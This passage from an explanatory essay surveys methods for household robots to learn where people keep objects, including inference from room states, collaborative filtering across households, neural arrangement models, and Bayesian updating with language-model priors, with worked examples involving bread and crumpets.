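*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples histories instead. Its method, Deep RLSP, works backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts which action the person has just taken, and another predicts the state before that action. After a few steps back, the method simulates forwards what a person with the current weights would do from there. It then adjusts the weights according to the difference between the two simulations. If the current weights favour broken vases, the simulated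 person breaks the vase in the forward simulation. The vase was intact throughout the backward simulation, so the weight on broken vases falls.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress states into a few numbers and reconstruct them, mostly from examples of random behaviour. Lindner and colleagues couldn't learn the features from the observed state because a flexible enough network could account for a single state by rewarding only that state.

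The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies that run, hop or balance. They first trained a controller on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states from that controller's behaviour. With ten states of a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, Deep RLSP scored 7,917, compared with 13,361 for the original controller. A much simpler method, which just rewards states that resemble the observed ones, scored 12,829. Simulating the past lowered the score in this case, probably because a single state is enough to show that the cheetah is running backwards.

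Considering the past helped when the behaviour was less obvious. From a single state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, while the policies based on resemblance looked nothing like the original. Lindner and colleagues also tested both methods in the small worlds of the 2019 paper, using the features supplied there. Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had, but the resemblance method inferred that nobody should use up batteries. So a robot may not need to consider the past if it only has to keep a room as it found it, but it does if people have given something up to get what they wanted.

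Applying this to a home would be hard. The cheetah's state includes the speed of every joint, which shows much of what it was just doing, and a photograph of a kitchen has nothing comparable. Lindner and colleagues also had to limit the backward simulation to ten steps, because errors build up and results were worse with up to 30. Habits form over weeks, so ten steps would cover very little unless each step was a whole shopping trip. The researchers add that a room may be messy only because its owner is too busy to clean it.

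Both versions of RLSP assume that one person shaped the environment, but most homes contain several people, and the place where the bread ends up may be a compromise between them. A robot may have to work out who moved what before it can attribute a preference to anyone. *MARPLE* (2024) tests this ability. Two simulated people do household chores and leave evidence behind, and the system has to judge which of them more likely caused a particular state, such as the laundry being on.

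Chandra and colleagues also dropped the assumptions that the number of steps is fixed and that the person had finished. RLSP would take milk on the breakfast table to mean that the person had finished. Their method considers paths of every length and assumes that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any point along a path. It traces these paths backwards from the snapshot, much as graphics software traces light from the camera back to the lamp. It needed about 10 samples for each possible goal, whereas an earlier method had needed over 300,000 on a simple grid.

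In one test, someone was spelling a word with letter blocks when a fire alarm interrupted them, and the model had to infer which word they wanted and which blocks they had touched. A household robot that tidies must similarly distinguish things people placed from things that were already there. The model's answers correlated strongly with those of the experiments' 200 participants, which shows that the method reasons about snapshots much as people do, though people can also be wrong about what a stranger was doing. The method also assumes a single goal and checks every possible goal in turn, which would be slow for a kitchen full of separate preferences.

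### Adding a language model

RLSP requires hand-written features, and Deep RLSP learns features with no obvious meaning, so neither is convenient for representing a preference such as keeping bread beside the butter.

In *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), a vision-language model reads a description of the task and pictures of a person's demonstration, then writes the features as a short program. A separate algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce the demonstration, and the model revises its features wherever the robot's behaviour still differs from the person's. *ELEMENTAL* divides the work this way because language models are good at naming what might matter in a task but poor at working out how much each thing should count. On standard simulated robot tasks, its success rate was 42.3% better than that of earlier methods. Its reward has the same form as RLSP's, θᵀf(s),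 so the features could in principle also be used for state-based inference.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the entire reward function as code, which people can read and check. The model improves the code through repeated rounds of variation and selection. When a person behaves differently in two scenes and the instruction doesn't explain why, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to suggest a hidden preference that would explain the difference.

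Such suggestions are still often wrong. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro saw demonstrations and then correctly identified about 63% of people's preferences between options and 52% of their preferences about sequences. Newer models may do better, but I would expect lower scores if the model had only a photograph of the kitchen, which shows the result of someone's actions but not the actions themselves.

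*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a study of how people interpret each other's actions, may offer the most promising way to combine a language model with a probabilistic one. The language model supplies the parts that depend on the situation, and a fixed probabilistic model weighs the value of the goal against physical effort and the downsides that come with a relationship. For the bread, a language model could list what the household might want, and a model like RLSP's could compute how often each would leave half a loaf in the fridge.

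All four of these systems learn from actions, however, and a robot that has just arrived in a home hasn't seen any. The language model would also have to supply the missing histories, such as a guest who tidied up after dinner or a household that always chills its bread. The robot's conclusion would then depend on the probability the model assigned to each one. Language models tend to underestimate how much people vary, so the robot might well attribute the chilled bread to a guest rather than to the household's preference.

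## Learning a household's organisation from its arrangements and from other households

A robot can also use the half loaf without working out how it got into the fridge. It can look for other households that keep bread there and check where they put their crumpets. Suppose that 14 out of 100 households chill their bread, as in the 2012 poll, and that 10 of those 14 and 5 of the other 86 chill their crumpets (the crumpet figures are invented). A robot that averages over all 100 households would estimate a 15% chance that crumpets belong in the fridge, while one that uses only the households that chill bread would estimate 10/14, or 71%.

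However, exact matches become rare as more habits are compared. If 14% of people have each of three independent habits, only about 3 people in 1,200 have all three. Researchers therefore describe each household with a few numbers and treat households with similar numbers as similar.

### Rating pairs of objects

*Robot, Organize my Shelves!* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) adapts collaborative filtering, the method film and shopping sites use to recommend things that customers with similar tastes have liked. Each rating is for a pair of objects, and is 1 if the person wants both in the same container and 0 if not. The robot can ask the person for these ratings or work them out by looking in the cupboards. Ten visible objects give it 45 ratings, one for each pair.

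It then predicts person j's missing rating for pair i:

r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

The term μ is the mean rating over all pairs and people. The term bᵢ is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and low for pairs like sugar and tuna. The term bⱼ reflects how readily this person generally puts things together. The last term multiplies two short lists of numbers, sᵢ for the pair and tⱼ for the person. Each list has three numbers in the experiments. An algorithm fits all of these values to the known ratings, with a small penalty on large values.

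The formula contains both kinds of prior. μ + bᵢ is an average over everybody, and sᵢ · tⱼ adjusts it towards people with similar habits. Suppose each list has one number, and the first three terms add up to 0.2 for bread and butter. In this home the two share a shelf, so the rating is 1, which is 0.8 more than expected. If s is 0.8 for this pair, t has to be about 1. Suppose crumpets and butter also start at 0.2, with an s of 0.6. Their predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, so the crumpets probably belong with the butter. Both pairs have a high s because earlier users who kept bread with butter tended to keep crumpets there too.

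The penalty has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so a household is treated as average until there is evidence that it isn't. But Abdo and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.01, and in the example a single rating moves t from 0 to 0.99.

The predicted ratings can conflict. Someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. The robot therefore treats the objects as a network, with stronger links between pairs that have higher ratings. It divides the network into groups, cutting as little total link strength as it can, and puts each group in its own container.

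If no earlier user has rated an object, the robot uses the product categories of online shops. It measures the similarity of two products by dividing the depth of their lowest shared category by the average depth of the two products. In one hierarchy, canned tuna is at depth 2, canned beans are at depth 3, and both come under "canned foods" at depth 1, so their similarity is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The robot can then estimate a rating for the pair salt and coffee from the rating for the pair pepper and coffee.

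Abdo and colleagues collected more than 1,200 surveys about toys and groceries. In one experiment, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. They disagreed about how many categories there were, with four people using four boxes, seven using five and four using all six. The researchers report that their method predicted people's preferences accurately and improved as it received more ratings.

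### Choosing a particular place

Groups are enough if all the containers are identical shelves, but a kitchen has a fridge, drawers and cupboards. In *Learning User's Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods* (2016), Brawner and Littman extended the approach to specific places. They showed online workers one of four kitchen layouts and asked where they would put 111 common items, with about 25 workers per layout.

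Their system gives each place two scores, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. One score depends on how well the new item goes with the best-matching item already there. The other depends on the kind of place (such as a drawer, a high cupboard or a refrigerator) and on where other people put the item. The system combines the two scores, a and b, using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), and picks the place with the lowest result.

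Suppose each place gets two scores for crumpets, one from the household's own arrangement and one from general common sense, with lower scores being better. The fridge scores 0.1 on the first because the butter is there, but 0.9 on the second because few people chill crumpets. The cupboard scores 0.6 and 0.2. The harmonic mean is 0.18 for the fridge and 0.30 for the cupboard, so the crumpets go in the fridge. An ordinary average would favour the cupboard, at 0.4 against 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so strong support from one source can outweigh weak support from the other. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a probability near zero from either source can rule a place out.

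Brawner and Littman trained the system on three kitchens and tested it on the fourth, after revealing where each person kept 0, 28, 56 or 83 of the items. With nothing revealed, the score based on neighbouring items did no better than random guessing, because the system treated every place as empty. The score based on kinds of place still predicted a substantial share of locations. When some of the person's placements were revealed, combining the two scores worked best. The robot could also ask about items whose scores were inconclusive, but this meant bothering the user more often.

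The fourth kitchen had a new layout but the same kinds of storage and the same 111 items as the others. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar object or a bathroom.

### Compressing a person into a preference vector

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) presents NeatNet, a system that predicts exact positions for objects, such as where the fork goes on a dining table. One network compresses one or more scenes that a person has arranged into a preference vector, a short list of numbers that describes the person's habits. A second network takes this vector and the names of some objects, and predicts coordinates for each.

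The first network is a graph neural network, which treats each object as a point connected to all the others. Each point starts with the object's coordinates and an embedding of its name, and the network learns which of the other objects matter most for it. Training minimises

‖predicted positions − actual positions‖² + β KL(q(u | scene) ‖ p(u))

Here u is the preference vector, q is the network's estimate of u from the scene, and p is a Gaussian prior centred on zero. KL measures how far q departs from p, and β sets the weight of this term. The vector is too short to store every object's position, so the network has to encode habits that explain many positions at once. When Kapelyukh and Johns plotted the vectors for dining tables, those of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

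The researchers recruited 75 people through social media to arrange two abstract scenes in a simulator, a dining table and an office desk. They trained NeatNet on the arrangements of 67 people, and the other 8 rated its output out of 10. When NeatNet tidied a scene for which the person's own arrangement was in its input, it scored 8.76 on average. The average was 3.63 when the researchers replaced the person's preference vector with zeros, and 2.70 when they put each object at its average position among the training users.

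These comparisons make personalisation look more valuable than it probably is. If half of people put the fork on the left and half on the right, averaging their positions puts it in the middle, which suits neither group. Kapelyukh and Johns also tested a model that isn't personalised but allows for several common positions. It averaged 7.40 on the dining table and desk scenes, while NeatNet averaged 9.01. Personalisation therefore added about 1.6 points over a sensible general model, and most of the rest of the gap came from averaging incompatible positions.

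Copying the person's own arrangement scored 8.51, slightly below NeatNet's 8.76. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that NeatNet uses what it has learned about other people to correct small slips in the person's own arrangement. That is plausible, but with eight raters the difference could easily be due to chance. The same correction could also remove a deliberate quirk.

In another test, they hid one object on the dining table and had each method predict where it was. The results table shows the average error in centimetres.

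| Hidden object | Average position | Neutral vector | NeatNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 11.42 | 13.20 | 5.72 |
| Fork | 15.06 | 14.98 | 1.18 |
| Knife | 13.48 | 13.38 | 1.44 |
| Plate | 1.64 | 2.88 | 1.96 |

Personalisation helped enormously with the fork and not at all with the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same place.

NeatNet could also place a laptop, which was not in its training data, by using the positions of objects with related names. Raters gave its placement 9.16. A simpler method, which put the laptop next to the object with the most similar name, scored 1.70 because that object was the computer under the desk. NeatNet could also carry a person's habits, such as sorting by colour rather than shape, from one abstract scene to another. It scored 9.65 for this, compared with 5.88 for copying a random user from the training data.

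Generalising to new furniture is harder. NeatNet learns coordinates for particular scenes, and Ramachandruni and Chernova found that it didn't transfer to new environments. A robot can't use a version trained on one dining table to choose a shelf in an unfamiliar fridge.

### Completing the arrangement already there

*ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) takes a partly filled set of containers and a list of objects to put away, and picks a container for each object. If a pantry has cereal on one shelf and pasta on another, a new box of oatmeal should go with the cereal. The system does this without using the user's history or comparing the user with named earlier users.

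Each object starts with an embedding, a list of numbers, from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge about how words relate. A neural network adjusts the embeddings based on the whole scene, so that objects that belong together in the finished arrangement have similar embeddings. The system puts a new object in the container whose contents are, on average, most similar to it. The same object can have different embeddings in different scenes. In one pair of examples, the only clue to how the person organises things is whether a pen or a cloth shares a container with a pot.

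The researchers used rules to generate about 8,000 finished arrangements of 28 types of object, then removed objects to create partly filled scenes. Some arrangements grouped objects by what kind of thing they were, by shop category or by how people handle them. Others put one of each object in every container, as someone might when packing lunches. The researchers did not give the network the name of the rule behind each arrangement.

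The table shows how often each method got a whole scene right when the objects were familiar. Abdo and colleagues' collaborative filter was given the identity of the rule that applied.

| Rule | ConSOR | Collaborative filter | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 99% | 89% | 36% |
| Shop category | 99% | 93% | 41% |
| How people handle it | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| One of each | 100% | 0% | 4% |

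The collaborative filter failed completely on the last rule because it puts similar objects together, and this rule separates them. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do. With ten object types that weren't in the training data, ConSOR still got 91% to 100% of scenes right. It did worst on shop categories, which the researchers think differ most from the relations in ConceptNet.

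ConSOR has little evidence to work from in a sparse scene, and none in an empty fridge. It also assumes that the robot knows which objects are already in the right place. The robot can tell this easily when the new things are in shopping bags, but less easily in an untidy living room. In Georgia Tech's *New Robot Learns Object Arrangement Preferences Without User Input*, Ramachandruni says that when a robot has several ideas about how to organise a home, it may be easier just to ask.

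### Real people and small samples

Ramachandruni and Chernova later tested all four methods on arrangements by 72 people, in a benchmark where systems built on language models did better. In familiar environments, ConSOR put 37% of objects in the right place, compared with 28% for both the collaborative filter and NeatNet, and 23% for Brawner and Littman's method. ConSOR's earlier scores came from scenes arranged by four simple rules, which real people don't follow. Those scores counted only scenes with no mistakes, so the fall is even larger than it looks.

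The low scores of NeatNet and of Brawner and Littman's method probably also reflect a shortage of data. The 72 people were divided among 15 environments, so each method had about four other people to match a new person against. In its original experiment, NeatNet had 67.

### Other households compared with text

Data from other households can show which habits go together, even when the words don't suggest a link. For example, people who chill their bread might also tend to keep their medicines in the kitchen. Word embeddings wouldn't reveal this, but a collaborative filter could find it if enough people had reported both. But text covers far more objects, so Abdo and colleagues, Kapelyukh and Johns, and ConSOR all used it for objects missing from their arrangement data.

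The data from people also has a weakness, because most of these participants answered surveys or arranged simulated rooms and didn't show the researchers their own cupboards. Someone with five minutes to organise an imaginary kitchen may arrange it more neatly than their own.

All of these methods need some evidence to determine which people a household resembles. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* avoids this by using residents' traits to predict which rooms their belongings are in. A robot could use these predictions before it has seen where anything is kept, but two people with the same traits may still keep their keys in different places.

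### A household that resembles no other

If a household keeps its bread in the oven and no earlier user did anything similar, a prior averaged over all people will be wrong about where the household keeps its bread, but may well be right about where it keeps its plates.

A prior based on similar people may not do any better. In Abdo and colleagues' formula, if earlier users hardly differed in whether they kept bread with the baking trays, s for that pair is close to zero, so seeing the two together barely changes t. The robot can record where the bread is, but it can't infer from this where the crumpets should go. For everything else, it relies on other habits the household shares with earlier users.

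It can also match the household with the wrong people. From the bread alone, the robot can't distinguish someone who keeps it in the fridge because the kitchen has mice from someone who wants it next to the butter. The robot may then confidently put the crumpets in the fridge, which is fine, but leave the flour in a paper bag in the cupboard, where the mice can get at it. An averaged prior would also misplace the flour, but it wouldn't have treated the chilled bread as evidence for doing so.

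ConSOR doesn't need to find a similar household, so it can handle an unusual one if the visible arrangement follows a pattern like those in its training data. A shelf for everything someone needs before work might not follow such a pattern, because those objects may have little else in common.

Fashae and colleagues describe preferences as weights on their four considerations, such as convenience and what most people would expect. A household could have a set of weights that nobody else shared. A person could also read and correct the weights, which is hard to do with NeatNet's vector. Collin and Ayub train their small model on one user's placements, so the habits of people unlike the user can't affect its predictions, but it has much less data to learn from.

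## Updating a general prior on household evidence with Bayes' rule

Even in a home unlike any other, a robot can start with an estimate based on what people generally do and revise it as it learns about the household. Bayes' rule determines how far each observation should move the estimate. To use the rule, the designer must decide what the robot is estimating (where the household keeps one object, or which general habit it follows) and how many observations the prior should count as.

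### Treating the prior as earlier sightings

Suppose a language model gives bread a probability of 0.6 for the counter, 0.3 for the pantry and 0.1 for the fridge. These figures are illustrative, as are all the later ones for bread, crumpets and other baked goods. The robot then finds bread in the fridge on four separate occasions. A simple way to combine the two sources is to treat the prior as a number of earlier sightings, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. Their total is the prior strength, κ. (It is unrelated to Fleiss' kappa.)

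If κ is 5, the prior counts as 3 sightings on the counter, 1.5 in the pantry and 0.5 in the fridge. The robot adds the real sightings and computes each place's share of the total:

posterior share = (κp + c) / (κ + n)

Here p is the prior probability of the place, c is the number of sightings there, and n is the number of sightings anywhere. If κ is 5, the fridge's share is (0.5 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.50, which makes it the most likely place. If κ is 20, the fridge's share is (2 + 4)/(20 + 4) = 0.25. The counter's share is then 0.50, so the robot keeps putting the bread there.

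Let q be the share of its loaves that a household puts in each place. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that these shares vary across households according to a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of q^(κp − 1) over all the places. The likelihood of the sightings is proportional to the product of q^c. Multiplying the two adds c to each exponent, so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with κp + c in place of κp, and its mean is the posterior share above.

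The same formula shows how many sightings it takes before the robot favors the fridge over the counter. If every sighting is in the fridge, the fridge's share is (0.1κ + n)/(κ + n) and the counter's is 0.6κ/(κ + n). The fridge's share is larger when 0.1κ + n > 0.6κ, or n > 0.5κ. That takes 3 sightings if κ is 5, and 11 if κ is 20. In general, the number of sightings has to exceed κ times the gap between the two prior probabilities. A less consistent household needs more sightings. If a quarter of the sightings are on the counter, they cancel out another quarter in the fridge, and the threshold rises to n > κ.

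The robot should also avoid counting the same decision more than once. If it photographs the same loaf in the fridge on four mornings, it has seen the result of only one decision.

### How strong the prior should be

In this formula, κ describes how much households differ from one another, not how confident the language model is. A large κ means that every household divides its bread between places in roughly the same proportions as the population. When κ is small, each household has its own habit and mostly keeps to it. The prior should therefore be weak where households differ widely.

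A designer can estimate κ from homes where someone has recorded the same type of object at least twice. Let A be the probability that two sightings in the same home are in the same place, and A₀ the probability for two sightings in different homes. Under the Dirichlet model,

A = (1 + κA₀) / (1 + κ), so κ = (1 − A) / (A − A₀)

For bread, A₀ is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A κ of 20 would imply that two loaves in the same home share a place 49% of the time, compared with 46% for loaves in different homes. This seems far too low. If loaves in the same home shared a place 91% of the time, κ would be 0.2, and seeing one loaf in the fridge would raise the fridge's probability from 0.10 to 0.85. The robot would learn the household's habit almost immediately, but one loaf misplaced by a guest would mislead it just as fast.

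The location of reading glasses, by contrast, may vary almost as much within a home as between homes. In that case, A is close to A₀ and κ is large, so the robot should give little weight to where it last saw them when it predicts where they will be next week.

A hierarchical model makes these estimates for many types of object at once. It assumes that each household's shares come from a Dirichlet distribution with a separate κ for each type of object, then finds the parameter values that make the sightings across all the homes most probable. Four sightings in this household's fridge and none elsewhere have a probability of about 0.0039 if κ is 5 and 0.0006 if κ is 20, so they are about 7 times as probable under the weaker prior. Data from many homes would show whether such consistency is typical.

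*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used language-model priors in a hierarchical model of adverse events in clinical trials. With 80% of the training data, this model performed at least as well as one that used all the data and took its priors from a meta-analysis. Data on household habits are scarcer than data on side effects, so a similar reduction in the data needed would be useful, but language-model priors may be less accurate for household habits than for medicine.

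### Why the language model should not set its own weight

A designer without data from other homes might ask the language model to rate its confidence, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested both ideas on prediction problems with little data. They described each problem to Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had the model estimate how strongly each feature affected the outcome (for example, how a home's features affect its price) and how uncertain each estimate was.

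The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Depending on the problem, their intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true values. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Someone who asks a model 100 times where bread goes and enters the answers as 100 pseudo-counts has set κ to 100. The household would then have to put its bread in the fridge more than 50 times before the robot did the same.

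Zou and Liu got better results when the data set the strength of the prior. They kept the language model's guesses as the centre of a Gaussian prior and chose its precision α, the inverse of its variance, to satisfy

α = γ / ‖fitted values − guesses‖²

γ is roughly the number of effects that the data determine well. If the fitted values are far from the guesses, α is small and the prior has little influence. Setting α this way cut the harm from wrong guesses to about a quarter of what it was under a standard prior with a variance of 1.

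They also derived how long a prior remains useful. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, δ is the error in a guess, τ is the standard deviation of the prior around it, and σ is the noise in each observation. The guess then reduces the average squared error, compared with having no prior, for up to

n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

observations. If δ² is at most 2τ², it helps however many observations there are. For example, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the guess helps for the first 4 observations if τ is 0.1 and for the first 14 if τ is 0.3. So a wrong guess does much less damage if the prior admits that it might be wrong.

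Even so, the language models' knowledge often helped little. On 18 further problems, their guesses improved on the best conventional prior in six cases and did worse in four. Conventional priors for household tidying are much easier to improve on, since they contain no information about items such as bread. Still, the study suggests that a designer should test a language-model prior on real homes before giving it much weight.

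### Updating on a rule

The pseudo-count model learns about each type of object separately. Seeing four loaves of bread in the fridge doesn't change its estimate of where crumpets go. To apply what it has learned about one type of object to another, the robot needs hypotheses about placement rules, such as "baked goods go in the fridge".

Suppose the prior probability of this rule is 0.05. A baked item turns up in the fridge with probability 0.9 if the household follows the rule and 0.1 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so each baked item multiplies the odds by 9. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. After the robot sees a loaf in the fridge, the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. After it sees a bag of rolls there on another day, they rise to 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81.

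The robot can now predict where the household wants its crumpets, though it has never seen any in this home. It averages over whether the household follows the rule and gets a probability of 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75 that the household wants them in the fridge.

This is faster than counting sightings of a single object. With κ at 5, two loaves in the fridge would raise its share for bread to only 0.36, and its share for crumpets would stay at the prior. Rules learn faster partly because they pool evidence from loaves, rolls and anything else they cover. They also make the stronger assumption that a household either has the habit or doesn't, so each sighting multiplies the odds instead of adding one to a count. A pseudo-count model with a κ of 0.2 would learn about bread just as fast, but seeing bread still wouldn't change its estimate for crumpets.

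The robot may learn the wrong rule. If the rules about bread, baked goods and anything that grows mould have prior probabilities of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, their odds remain 8:5:3 however many loaves the robot sees. The language-model prior therefore decides how the robot generalises until it sees something that the rules treat differently. For example, crackers in the cupboard would have a probability of 0.1 under the baked-goods rule and 0.9 under the mould rule, so finding them there would change the odds between those two rules from 5:3 to 5:27.

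Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the sightings are independent once the robot knows whether the household follows the rule. This assumption fails for items that someone put away together. If a guest unpacked the shopping and put the loaf in the fridge, the rolls from the same bag probably went in too. Suppose that, in a household without the rule, the rolls have a probability of 0.7 of being in the fridge if the loaf is there. Their likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the posterior is 0.38 instead of 0.81. A robot that can't tell who put things away, or when, could at least treat each shopping trip as a single observation.

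### When the home provides no evidence

The same calculation applies to state-based inference, where the posterior over preferences is

p(θ | s₀) ∝ p(s₀ | θ) p(θ)

In the room with the far-away vase, the likelihood p(s₀ | θ) is about the same whether or not Alice cares about vases, so the posterior equals the prior. If a language model gives a probability of 0.95 that people want their vases intact, the robot's probability is still 0.95 after it looks at the room, so it should walk around the vase.

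Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the weight on broken vases stayed near zero. It would have stayed negative under a prior centred on a negative weight, and the robot would have spared the vase if the weight was negative enough.

A better prior could also correct some false inferences, such as Alice's supposed liking for carpets. A prior tightly concentrated around zero for carpets would have kept the carpet weight small. The Gaussian's standard deviation plays a similar role to κ, except that a larger standard deviation makes the prior weaker. Shah and colleagues found that varying it changed the balance between what the robot inferred and what it had been told to do, because a wider prior allows larger inferred weights. They used one standard deviation for all features, but a language model could suggest a different centre and spread for each.

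Such a prior has to use the same features as the likelihood, so someone has to translate general knowledge about fragile belongings into a weight on the number of broken vases. It also protects only what people usually value. A language model might classify a child's cardboard castle in a corner as rubbish, and if nobody walks there, the castle's survival would be little evidence that anyone wants it kept.

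### Zero probabilities, overconfidence and double counting

Bayes' rule can't raise a prior probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. A tiny prior can be overcome, but it takes more evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 9, a rule that starts at one in a million needs seven independent sightings to become more likely than not. Pseudo-counts are less sensitive to a tiny prior. If the fridge starts at 0.001 and κ is 5, four sightings there raise its share to 0.44.

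In practice, a true hypothesis usually has zero prior probability because it is missing from the list, rather than because the designer set it to zero. *AutoToM* (2025), which uses a language model to infer people's goals and beliefs from their actions, removes unlikely hypotheses before the Bayesian calculation. This saves computation, but it could discard the correct explanation for a household that keeps its bread in the oven. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD, a method that adds and removes hypotheses during a conversation. A household robot could do the same when none of its rules predicts what it sees, provided it has kept enough of the old evidence to test the new rule fairly.

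If the prior includes the right hypothesis but is overconfident, one remedy is to mix it with a vaguer prior, so that the robot adapts quickly to an unusual home but still benefits from common sense in an ordinary one. Suppose the robot gives 90% of the weight to the language-model prior for bread, with κ at 20, and 10% to a vague prior equivalent to one sighting in each of the three places. The four sightings in the fridge have a probability of about 0.0006 under the first and 0.067 under the second. The weight on the vague prior rises to 93%, and the fridge's overall share becomes 0.68, compared with 0.25 under the language-model prior alone. If all four sightings had been on the counter, the language-model prior would have kept 95% of the weight.

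Zou and Liu compared a mixture of this kind with a gate that either accepts the language model's guess or rejects it. The gate accepted a harmful prior on one problem. The mixture was safer, and its relative regret, a measure of the error it added, stayed within 7.5% in every test on outside data.

Another remedy is tempering, which raises each prior probability to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. With a power of 0.5, a prior of 0.98 for the counter and 0.02 for the fridge becomes 0.875 and 0.125. Tempering changes the probabilities themselves, while lowering κ only makes them easier to override. The difference matters on the robot's first day, when it has no sightings and κ has no effect on where it puts the bread.

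Tempering a prior over a whole kitchen can make unusual placements too common. Suppose each of 20 objects has a 0.9 probability of being in its usual place and 0.1 of being in one other place. A typical kitchen then has two unusual placements. With a power of 0.5, the 0.1 becomes 0.25, and a typical kitchen has five. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem with priors over images. Reducing the power moved the samples away from the kind of image the original prior described, rather than just making them more varied. The designer of a household system should therefore check the tempered prior against real homes, since the language model may be overconfident about where bread is kept but right about plates.

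Double counting is easier to overlook. Suppose the designer asks for the prior in a prompt that also describes what is in the household's fridge. If the language model takes the loaf into account, it may already have raised the probability of the baked-goods rule from 0.05 to 0.32. The robot then multiplies the odds by 9 for the same loaf and reaches 0.81, as if it had seen two loaves. The designer should ask for the prior without including any household evidence in the prompt, and should use a model that has no memory of earlier conversations about the home.

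In experiments, a language model's prior will seem better than it would be in a new home if the model saw the test data during training. Zou and Liu guarded against this by including housing data from after the models were trained and by repeating the test with the features' names removed. Without the names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same uninformative prior every time.

The likelihood can also be wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that people's mistakes are often systematic, while many models treat them as random noise. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because they may have passed the doughnut shop on the way to the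 café and given in.

False beliefs have a similar effect. Someone may put bread in the fridge because they think it stays fresh longer there, when it goes stale faster. The robot would correctly learn where they keep their bread but misunderstand why. More sightings would only make it more confident in the wrong explanation, because the likelihood doesn't allow for the person being mistaken.

### Using a language model for parts of the calculation

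Several systems use a language model to supply hypotheses or likelihoods and then do the Bayesian arithmetic separately. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested this on a story about someone choosing a restaurant. The person walks past a Chinese restaurant, sees that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

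GPT-4o first wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. At each step, it estimated how probable each move would be under each hypothesis, and the system updated the posterior. After the last step, the correct hypothesis had a probability of 48.4%. When GPT-4o received the same hypotheses and did all the reasoning in one response, it gave this hypothesis 11.9%, and when it answered directly, it gave 1.2%. The person ended up at the Chinese food, and two other prompting methods became more confident that the person preferred it. A robot that sees only the final state of a kitchen could easily make the same mistake.

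The main results used a uniform prior over the hypotheses, so they show the value of explicit likelihoods and updating but not of a language model's general expectations. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, did use the language model to set the prior, though only in part. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person wants to read. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. The weight for the feature with rank i then has the prior

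θᵢ ~ wᵢ × N(0, σ²), with wᵢ = 1.2 − 0.12i

The more important a feature is, the wider its prior. The mean is always zero, so the prior contains a guess about which topics people disagree on, but not about whether this person likes them. For a kitchen, this would be like knowing that people differ more about where they keep bread than where they keep plates, without knowing where most people keep either.

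OPEN represents the posterior with a set of hypothetical users, each with their own preference weights. It asks the real user to choose between two kinds of article, selected to give the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. If a hypothetical user's weights give the two options scores of U_a and U_b, the probability that they choose the first is 1/(1 + exp(U_b − U_a)). Suppose the real user chooses science over celebrity news. A hypothetical user who scores science 2 points higher would make this choice with probability 0.88, while one who scores it 1 point lower would do so with probability 0.27. The first therefore counts about three times as much as the second in the updated group. The system fits a Gaussian to this group and draws a new one from it before the next question.

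Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of six versions of the experiment. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's Bayesian model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. OPEN's questions were also more useful than the comparisons GPT-4 came up with by itself. However, none of the six versions replaced the ranking with an equal prior for every feature, so the experiment doesn't show how much the language model's general knowledge contributed.

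### Narrowing down a user's rules with questions

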